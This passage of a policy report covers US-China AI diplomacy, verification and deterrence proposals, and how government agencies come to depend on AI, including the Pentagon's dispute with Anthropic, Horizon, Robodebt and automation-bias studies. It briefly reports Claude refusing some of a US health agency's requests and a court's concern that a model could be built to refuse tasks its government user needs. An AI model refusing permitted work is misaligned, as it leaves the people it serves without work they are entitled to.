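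A state that wants to show it is not secretly training a stronger model has to let outsiders look into its data centres. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a proposal that limits what they see. An auditor sends cryptographic challenges to random chips, and a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. The method works only for chips the auditor knows about.

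### Two games

A state deciding whether to hold back has to guess what its rival will do. Game theory has two simple models of this choice, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. The versions used here differ in only one payoff. The table gives one state's payoffs on an arbitrary scale, and the rival faces the same payoffs with the roles reversed.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
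| **State holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **State races** | 5 in the prisoner's dilemma, 3 in the stag hunt | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both held back. The stag hunt takes its name from a story by the philosopher Rousseau, in which hunters need one another to catch a stag but any of them can catch a hare alone. In this game, a state prefers to hold back if its rival does, and races only if it fears that the rival will race.

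Let p be the probability a state assigns to its rival holding back. In the stag hunt, the expected payoff is 4p for holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, for racing. Holding back is better only if 4p is greater than p + 2, so p must be above two-thirds. A state that is 60% sure of its rival's restraint should still race, even though both would do best by holding back.

Verification changes both games. Suppose each side has an even chance of catching the other early enough to join the race, in which case both get 2. In the stag hunt, racing against a restrained rival is then worth 2.5 instead of 3, and holding back alone is worth 1 instead of 0. The state now needs to be only 40% sure that its rival will hold back. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same chance of detection cuts the reward for racing alone from 5 to 3.5, which is less than the 4 from joint restraint. The game becomes a stag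 hunt, and the state again needs to be two-thirds sure that its rival will hold back.

The inspections have to be frequent, though. If a rival needs only three months to pull ahead, an annual inspection will usually happen after it has already done so.

Which game describes AI competition depends on what each government thinks it would gain by leading alone. A government that expects lasting dominance is in a prisoner's dilemma. A government that expects a rushed project to produce a system nobody can control may be in a stag hunt. Formal models of racing and safety examine when rushing has that effect. The two governments may also disagree about what leading alone would bring. If Beijing would prefer joint restraint but believes that Washington wants dominance, it will put the probability of American restraint near zero and race too.

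### Promises not to use an advantage

The United States might try to reassure China without slowing its own AI development. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how it could promise not to threaten other countries' survival even if its AI gave it the power to do so. Patell and Guest call this power a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way in everything indefinitely. They doubt that AI will provide one, but a rival that expected the United States to gain it might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war.

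Such promises are difficult to believe for two reasons. A penalty that matters to the United States today might be trivial once AI has made the country far richer and stronger. American intentions may also change, because presidents change and power can make leaders more aggressive.

Patell and Guest therefore look for promises that a state would suffer for breaking, and find most of the usual ones weak. A president who breaks a public pledge risks embarrassment, but American voters may not punish him for breaking his word to an adversary, and a dominant country need not fear punishment by others. Spending money up front is also a weak way to prove good faith, because a state that plans to dominate its rivals would pay as readily as a peaceful one. It has even more to gain from avoiding an attack in the meantime.

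Escrow is more promising. The United States would hand over assets and get them back only if it kept its promise. This would give it a material reason for restraint, even if no one would disapprove of a breach. But if it put up $500 billion and thought dominance was worth $5 trillion, it would still break the promise. Governments have hardly ever used escrow for this.

The most ambitious option is to make the abuse impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help with it. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone with the weights can cheaply undo the training that makes them refuse. A rival would also have to verify that the systems it knew about were harmless and that no secret ones existed. Even a harmless system could help invent a weapon or build a successor with weaker safeguards.

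In the near term, the two researchers suggest holding regular diplomatic talks and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how a model should behave. They also discuss chips that limit what a model can learn to do, which may take several years to develop. They accept that diplomatic assurances prove little, since an aggressive state can give them too. But repeated meetings would let officials notice when the other side's intentions seem to be changing.

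The case for trying to reassure a rival rests on uncertainty. Suppose China sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 60% chance that the United States would then use it to destroy China's independence. The combined risk is 15%. If China would attack at any risk above 12%, modest reassurance that cut the last figure to 40% would be enough, because the combined risk would fall to 10%. If China were already certain that the United States was about to gain such an advantage, the same reassurance would only cut the risk from 60% to 40%, still well above the threshold. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests that restraint is easiest to demonstrate early, when governments see the least need for it.

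### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose to rely on threats instead of trust. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when they published *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state that saw a rival bidding for AI dominance would sabotage the rival's project. The state could start with covert cyberattacks on the training run and go as far as bombing the data centres. If every state expects this, none will make such a bid. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already describes the situation. To keep it stable, they want states to make clear how they would escalate and to build data centres away from cities.

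The idea does not depend on goodwill, and in terms of the two games it lowers the reward for racing. But nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, and an attack is hard to miss. A saboteur has to act before the danger is visible, by judging what a training run will produce. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 large training runs are bids for dominance, and spies correctly flag 18 of them but also flag 10% of the other 980. They would flag 116 runs, 98 of them ordinary. If a state sabotaged every flagged run, about five in six acts of sabotage would hit a project that threatened nobody, and its owner might retaliate.

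Sabotage may also delay a rival only briefly. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them and later installed many more.

States have also held back from attacking nuclear programmes when the target could hit back. American officials considered striking China's programme in the early 1960s, as did Soviet officials in 1969, but neither country attacked. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of a wide range of opinion on how likely preventive conflict is. If that estimate is too high, the threat of sabotage is weak, but if it is right, states urgently need better information about one another's projects, which again raises the problem of inspection.

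### Institutions modelled on nuclear treaties

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge University, wants an International AI Agency to carry out inspections. It would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Like the IAEA, it would promote research and share benefits, and it would monitor whether countries regulated their frontier developers properly. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, only countries that met the agency's standards could import the most advanced chips. The agreement would begin with a registry that gave each of these chips a unique ID, then add random audits and records of each change of owner.

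The industry's concentration favours this plan. According to Belfield, each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Frontier training also needs huge, visible data centres.

But the plan assumes that the most capable models will keep needing the most computing power. Egan cites a rate of improvement that halves the computing power needed every eight months. At that rate, a training run that needs 80,000 chips today will need 10,000 in two years. The agency would have to keep lowering its limit and inspecting more sites. Belfield acknowledges that major advances in algorithms, or in spreading training across many sites, would weaken the case for such institutions.

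Inspectors can also miss what a country does not declare. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted IAEA inspections, but after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors found that it had been running a large secret weapons programme. The IAEA then sought wider powers to look for undeclared sites. An AI agency would need such powers from the start, because a data centre can switch from serving customers to training a model without looking any different.

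China might also have less reason to join as its own chips improve. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200, the best chip it could buy under licence. He attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips but thought China was probably many years behind. The black-market prices for newer Nvidia chips support his view that China is far behind, so access to the best American hardware is probably still worth something in a negotiation.

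Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models in a joint project with companies. He argues that this could be safer and more legitimate than projects run by large technology companies or by single states. It would end racing among the members and could put strict security in a few places. But his plan leaves agreements with adversaries until last, after a pilot, a gradual increase in funding and the absorption of the remaining projects. Until then, China would face a single bloc with most of the world's advanced chips, which could easily convince it that its rivals were seeking dominance. Allies may also hesitate to join, after Washington cut them off from two American models in June.

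### The Baruch Plan and the order of concessions

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. On 14 June, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for an international body that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mines to processing plants, and inspect the rest. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. No country would be able to veto the punishment of violators.

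Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and work out controls afterwards. He also insisted on keeping the veto.

Each plan required the other side to make concessions first. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its bomb project under Baruch's plan while the Americans still had bombs. Gromyko's plan would have had the Americans destroy their bombs before anyone could check what the Soviets were doing. In terms of the two games, each government feared months or years of receiving the payoff for holding back alone.

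The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspectors either. A foreign survey of Soviet mines and factories would also have given American bombers a list of targets, and Moscow expected the United States and its friends to dominate any UN body. In December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949.

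Two sides can reduce the risk of going first by dividing a bargain into small steps. If each gives up a tenth of what it has and then checks the other, a side that cheats gets ahead by only one step. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles over about three years, while inspectors from each side watched the other's work. Missiles suited this method because inspectors could count them.

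Chips suit it fairly well for the same reason, but model weights do not, since no state can prove that it has deleted the last copy of a model. A workable bargain would therefore concern future training more than existing models. The United States might license a batch of chips in return for access to one Chinese data centre, then a larger batch for access to several. It would still take some risk at each step, because it could stop further deliveries but could not recover chips it had already delivered. Choosing inspectors would be at least as hard as it was in 1946, because people who understand a frontier training run well enough to inspect it could also learn from it, and many of them work for the companies they would inspect.

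### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The United States and China have agreed to much less than any of these proposals. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists both, along with an agreement between the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the White House's fact sheet also lists the dialogue and the channel. It says both sides agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while Xinhua's list calls it AI.

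Both governments put these commitments in writing, but they committed only to talk. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Without a definition of which incidents qualify, either government can stay silent about an accident and claim that it did not. A channel with vague rules is still useful to a government that wants to warn its rival. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* valued the new working groups for their potential to keep disputes from escalating.

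Sharing safety methods is so far only a stated intention. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Neither China's account of the leaders' meeting nine days later nor Bessent's reported remarks afterwards mention such an exchange.

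The meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI. In the same interview he gave a narrower version, that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. An automated drone strike on a single vehicle would violate the broad version but perhaps not the narrow one.

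China's account does not confirm either version. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi's general view that the two countries should keep AI under human control, but mentions no military agreement. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no mention of the agreement in any written statement from the talks. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how it would work. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise was much narrower, but both governments included it in their published accounts, so each could later hold the other to the same words.

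Trump changed his position on AI guardrails within two months, which gives a Chinese official estimating p a reason for caution. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he was publicly rejecting guardrails in September while his officials discussed them with the Chinese. After Shenzhen, he said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026).

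On 9 November six other countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The alerts could still be useful, since two of the leading American developers have promised to take part, but the Call creates no obligations between the United States and China.

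On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His appeal is not binding, and the United States is likely to resist it. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and Stan reports that Washington has asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could put the military understanding in writing.

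## How government agencies come to depend on AI

Governments can come to depend on AI from domestic companies as well as on foreign AI. Dependence usually develops within individual agencies, through small decisions about software, staff and contracts. An agency merely uses an AI system if its staff could stop using it tomorrow and still finish the same work, perhaps a little later. It relies on the system once managers plan around it, for example by setting deadlines that staff could not meet without it. It depends on the system when the work cannot continue without it and no replacement is quick or cheap.

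### From a cheap trial to dependence

Agencies often begin with a trial that costs them almost nothing. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government, announced that federal agencies could use OpenAI's ChatGPT for a year for $1 per agency. Anthropic offered its model Claude to all three branches of government for the same price. Both companies presumably expect to make money later from customers who have become used to their products.

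Government staff can quickly come to rely on an AI tool, before their employer knows whether it helps. In late 2024 the British government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's Copilot assistant for three months. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, and 82% did not want to go back to working without it. But the Department for Business and Trade, which evaluated its own use of Copilot over the same period, found no evidence that the time savings had made its staff more productive.

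An agency can easily replace an AI assistant that works only with text a clerk pastes into it. Replacing the assistant becomes harder once the agency connects it to case files and internal databases. Engineers have to build each connection, restrict who can see what, and test the result for security, and they would have to repeat much of that work for another model.

Next the agency changes its procedures. An office where two officers used to read every claim may have the model summarise the file and one officer approve the result. The supplier's choices can then interrupt the work, even if the supplier made them without considering the agency. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests, and the agency had to go to its supplier to resume the work. According to the U.S.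 District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic worked promptly with its partners and the government to solve the problem, and nothing suggests that it had acted in bad faith.

The saved time also gives managers a reason to cut staff. Twenty-six minutes is about 6% of a civil servant's working day. If a department with 10,000 staff cut 500 posts because of that saving, it would be 500 people short when it lost the tool. It could probably buy another model faster than it could recruit and train 500 people.

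Staff who stay can lose practice. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting precancerous growths. Before the system was introduced, doctors found growths in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, in examinations done without the AI at the same centres, they found them in 22.4%. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop, but the change appeared within months.

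Finally, contracts and security approvals make it hard to switch suppliers. An agency may have to pay a fee to leave a long contract early, and its records may be in a format that only the supplier's software can read. Security rules also limit which suppliers it can use. Anthropic spent 18 months in vetting before the Pentagon cleared it for top-secret work. A competitor that has not been vetted cannot take over at short notice, however good its model is.

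### How much governments use AI

The US Government Accountability Office found that AI projects at 11 federal agencies almost doubled, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Projects using generative AI, which produces text or images, rose from 32 to 282. In Britain, a 2023 National Audit Office survey of 87 public bodies found that 37% had deployed AI, usually for only one or two purposes, and that 70% were testing or planning it. These figures are old for such a fast-moving field and almost certainly understate present use. They also don't show how many of these projects an agency could stop.

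The American armed forces have gone further than most civilian offices. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial AI models, and it counted more than a million users within about two months. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official says he refuses to look at his team's work unless they have run it through AI at least once.

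Even so, most work on GenAI.mil looks more like use than dependence. Another official told Vincent that he could not build agents on the site or connect it to his inbox. The official said that with Claude, which he pays for at home, he can do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems.

The Maven Smart System has far fewer users but is much more deeply embedded. This Palantir software combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders find and select targets. It had more than 20,000 users by May 2025. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Claude was part of Maven, and the day before the attack President Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude.

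### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026), Anthropic says Claude was the first frontier model on classified networks.

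Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its terms for the public. They allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human. The software did not enforce these limits, and Anthropic could not see how the military used the model, so it depended on the Pentagon to follow the contract.

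During talks in autumn 2025 about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons by itself, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that existing law does not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. The government can already collect people's social media posts and gun permits, for example, but until recently it could not have analysed everyone's.

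The Pentagon replied that the law already limits what it may do, and that a private company should not add its own limits. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later testified that Anthropic had offered to grant exceptions if officers called the company in real time. A commander could reasonably refuse to fight on those terms. The Pentagon also has a democratic argument, since voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. But that argument still allows a company to decline a contract, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

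Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and threatened either to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

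Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered all agencies to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. Early in March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its offices to remove Claude within 180 days. Negotiations continued. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

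### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had invoked two laws. Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court, as the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* explains, and the two courts have disagreed.

The California court suspended the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. It found that the government had violated the constitutional right to free speech by punishing the company for public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Michael had warned in a memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but Anthropic showed with uncontradicted evidence that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, and by then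 argued mainly that it did not trust the company.

The appeals court in Washington took the opposite view of the second law on 25 September, by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports the majority's reasoning that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary. This concern is more about the next version of the model than the one already installed, so it still applies despite the finding that Anthropic cannot access the installed model. Any buyer of AI faces this risk, though the Pentagon tests each new model before using it and could reject one that refused such tasks.

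The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because since 2018 the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

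### How hard replacement proved

Trump's order tested how much different offices depended on Claude. Among civilian agencies, the Office of Personnel Management blocked access immediately, and the Treasury had removed the models within a week. The health department told its staff on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests that it had no list of its dependencies. Contractors also moved quickly. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* quotes a venture capital investor as saying that ten defence start-ups in his portfolio were already replacing Claude.

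Replacing Claude in classified work took much longer. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that in February an official admitted this would be difficult to do quickly because competitors were "just behind" in specialised government uses. Few substitutes were available. xAI had only recently signed an agreement for classified use, while Google's and OpenAI's models were on unclassified systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic's Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*. In June the Pentagon was still testing all three companies' models, as Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) describes.

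On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of classified work had moved off Claude, and that Maven had moved months earlier. The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. The Korean outlet inews24's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026) reports the Pentagon's explanation that the work missed an end-of-August target because Claude was built into several systems. Replacing Claude took about seven months, even though the military had an enormous budget and several willing suppliers.

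Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that replacing Claude had not affected operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster. Both men have reason to describe the move as a success, and neither gave measurements. But if they are even roughly right, the Pentagon could work without Claude despite having relied on it heavily.

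The test was also mild, because Anthropic kept supplying Claude during the transition and could not have switched off the installed copies. If the Pentagon had used the model only through Anthropic's servers, a cut-off on 27 February would have removed it from Maven the day before the war. The seven months measure how long replacement takes with a working system still in place, but not how the military would have managed without one.

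Anthropic had more money to lose, though little of it came from the Pentagon's own contract, which was worth $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year. Anthropic told the court that the full set of restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", because companies that sold to the government would have had to drop it. This power over Anthropic's other customers gave the government stronger and more lasting leverage than Anthropic had from supplying the Pentagon, which depended on its product for some months.

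The government still needed Anthropic, however. In April, while the government was defending the designation in court, the NSA and NASA reportedly began using Anthropic's new model, Mythos. An agency can replace a supplier's old model with a competitor's and still want the supplier's new one.

Michael now says it was a mistake for the Pentagon to rely on any single model. The Pentagon has since bought from several companies, and Sankar says that users building applications on Palantir's software can choose among models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia. This reduces dependence on any one developer. But all these models reach Maven's users through Palantir, which would be much harder to replace than any of the models.

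### When officials cannot check an output

An official who receives an answer from an AI system can accept it, ignore it or redo the work by hand. Once an agency has cut its staff, it has few people left to redo the work. An official who ignores the answer will take the blame if it turns out to have been right. Accepting the answer is therefore the easiest choice, even for an official who doubts it.

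Speed makes checking harder still. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. Assuming a 40-hour week, that cuts the time per strike from four hours of work to about 14 seconds, in which a person can do little more than confirm that a recommendation looks normal. Sankar insists that AI does not pick the targets and that targeting involves people. Other staff may check targets earlier or later, and the value of human approval depends on how much time they have.

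On the first day of the war, two American missiles hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired American general, thinks a human made the final decision. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so the public cannot tell which part of Maven produced the recommendation or whether Claude had any role in it.

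Officials involved in the inquiry into the strike on an Iranian school told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI was one of several causes, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article hostile to the administration, summarises their account. If the account is accurate, the causes made one another worse. An analyst with time and a recent photograph might have recognised a school, but an officer with only the system's recommendation and the same outdated image has nothing to check the recommendation against.

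Since the deadly strike on a school in Iran, the U.S. military's regional command has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. A second AI system could catch errors in the intelligence if it used newer or different evidence, but it would probably agree with the first if it used the same outdated images.

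### Horizon

Two older government scandals, Horizon and Robodebt, show in much more detail what happens when officials trust a computer they cannot check. Horizon was accounting software for post offices and Robodebt was a data-matching scheme built on simple arithmetic, so neither involved modern AI.

The British Post Office began installing the Horizon accounting software in its branches in 1999. The branches were run by subpostmasters, most of them self-employed, whom the Post Office held responsible for missing money. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded that the subpostmaster repay it. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them for theft, fraud or false accounting, using its right to bring private prosecutions. Some went to prison. The public inquiry reported in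 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

Prosecutors in England once had to show that a computer was working properly before they could use its records as evidence. Parliament repealed that rule in 1999, and courts then presumed that a computer was reliable unless someone produced evidence that it was not. To challenge the records, a subpostmaster therefore had to find a fault in software that she could not inspect.

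Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, held most of the evidence of the system's faults. It kept a log of known errors and detailed records of transactions. Its staff could also alter branch accounts remotely, though the Post Office denied this for years. Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Bridlington, called the helplines 91 times about unexplained shortfalls. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000. He could not afford a lawyer, lost in the High Court in 2007 and had to pay £321,000 in costs, which bankrupted him.

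The evidence reached court only after 555 people sued jointly. In December 2019 a High Court judge ruled that bugs in the Post Office's Horizon system could cause false shortfalls and had done so. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024. Yet the Post Office still depended on Horizon to run its branches in 2025 because the replacement was years late, even though a court had found that the system had helped convict innocent people.

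### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency used a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to find recipients who had understated their earnings. The agency based benefits on fortnightly earnings, but the tax office's figures covered the whole year. From 2015 the agency divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second half, when she claimed benefits. The averaging method spread this income evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appeared to have hidden A$13,000 while claiming. The method is accurate only for people with steady earnings, but many people claim benefits because their work is irregular.

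Officers had previously investigated such mismatches themselves, often by asking employers for payslips. The new scheme asked recipients to prove that the calculation was wrong, sometimes with payslips several years old. Without the manual work, the agency could send as many as 20,000 letters a week, up from about 20,000 a year. By the time the government abandoned the method in November 2019, it had claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "crude and cruel" and found it "neither fair nor legal".

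In Robodebt, the agency itself played much the same role as Fujitsu. It had the calculation and did not clearly explain it to the people who were supposed to refute it. From 2017, members of the appeals tribunal ruled against averaged debts in individual cases, but the government kept using the method for everyone else. Challenging those rulings might have produced a binding precedent, but the government did not do so. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt could not learn from them.

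In both the Horizon and Robodebt cases, officials presumed that the computer was right, someone other than the accused held the evidence, and a person who won an appeal could not stop the system from making the same mistake again. These failures did not require sophisticated software, and an agency that adopts a language model under the same conditions could repeat them. Some of the model's faults would be harder to expose. An expert could in principle trace Horizon's errors to particular lines of code, and anyone who knew Robodebt's formula could redo its calculation. A language model computes its answer from billions of numbers and may answer the same question differently the next time.

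An agency can prevent much of this before it signs a contract. It can require the supplier to keep the model's inputs and outputs and give them to anyone who appeals. It can also put the burden of proof on itself and let the appeals body suspend the system as well as correct individual cases. These terms cost money, and they are much easier to obtain before the agency depends on the supplier.

### Experiments on automation bias

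Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then saw a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to defer too much, and the tendency levelled off among people with more experience. If officials behave the same way, a short training course could make them defer too much by giving them confidence without much skill. But the participants were members of the public doing an unfamiliar task, and the study predates most government use of language models.

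Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. The doctors diagnosed the cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half received sound advice throughout, while the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% and the second 73.3%. The sample was small, but these were experts working in their own field, and the errors lowered their scores despite their training.

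Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) covers three experiments with 1,372 people, who answered reasoning puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. Participants could ask an AI assistant for help, and the researchers secretly controlled whether it answered correctly. In the first experiment, access to the assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 points when it was wrong. If the assistant is right with probability a, the average effect is

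25a − 15(1 − a) = 40a − 15

percentage points, so people gain from it on average if it is right more than 37.5% of the time. Most current models easily exceed that on ordinary office work. Deferring to a good machine is therefore often sensible, and an agency that only looks at average accuracy will see an improvement. The harm falls on the people in the cases that the machine gets wrong, because the official is now less likely to notice.

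The design of a review task also affects how often people catch an AI system's errors. Beck and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people review an AI system's suggestions in an image-labelling task. Some had to correct any error they reported, while others only had to report it. Those who had to make corrections were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. A benefits office that makes officers fill in a long form whenever they overrule the system should therefore expect them to overrule it less often, whether or not the system is right. In the same study, people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it.

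### When people do worse than the machine

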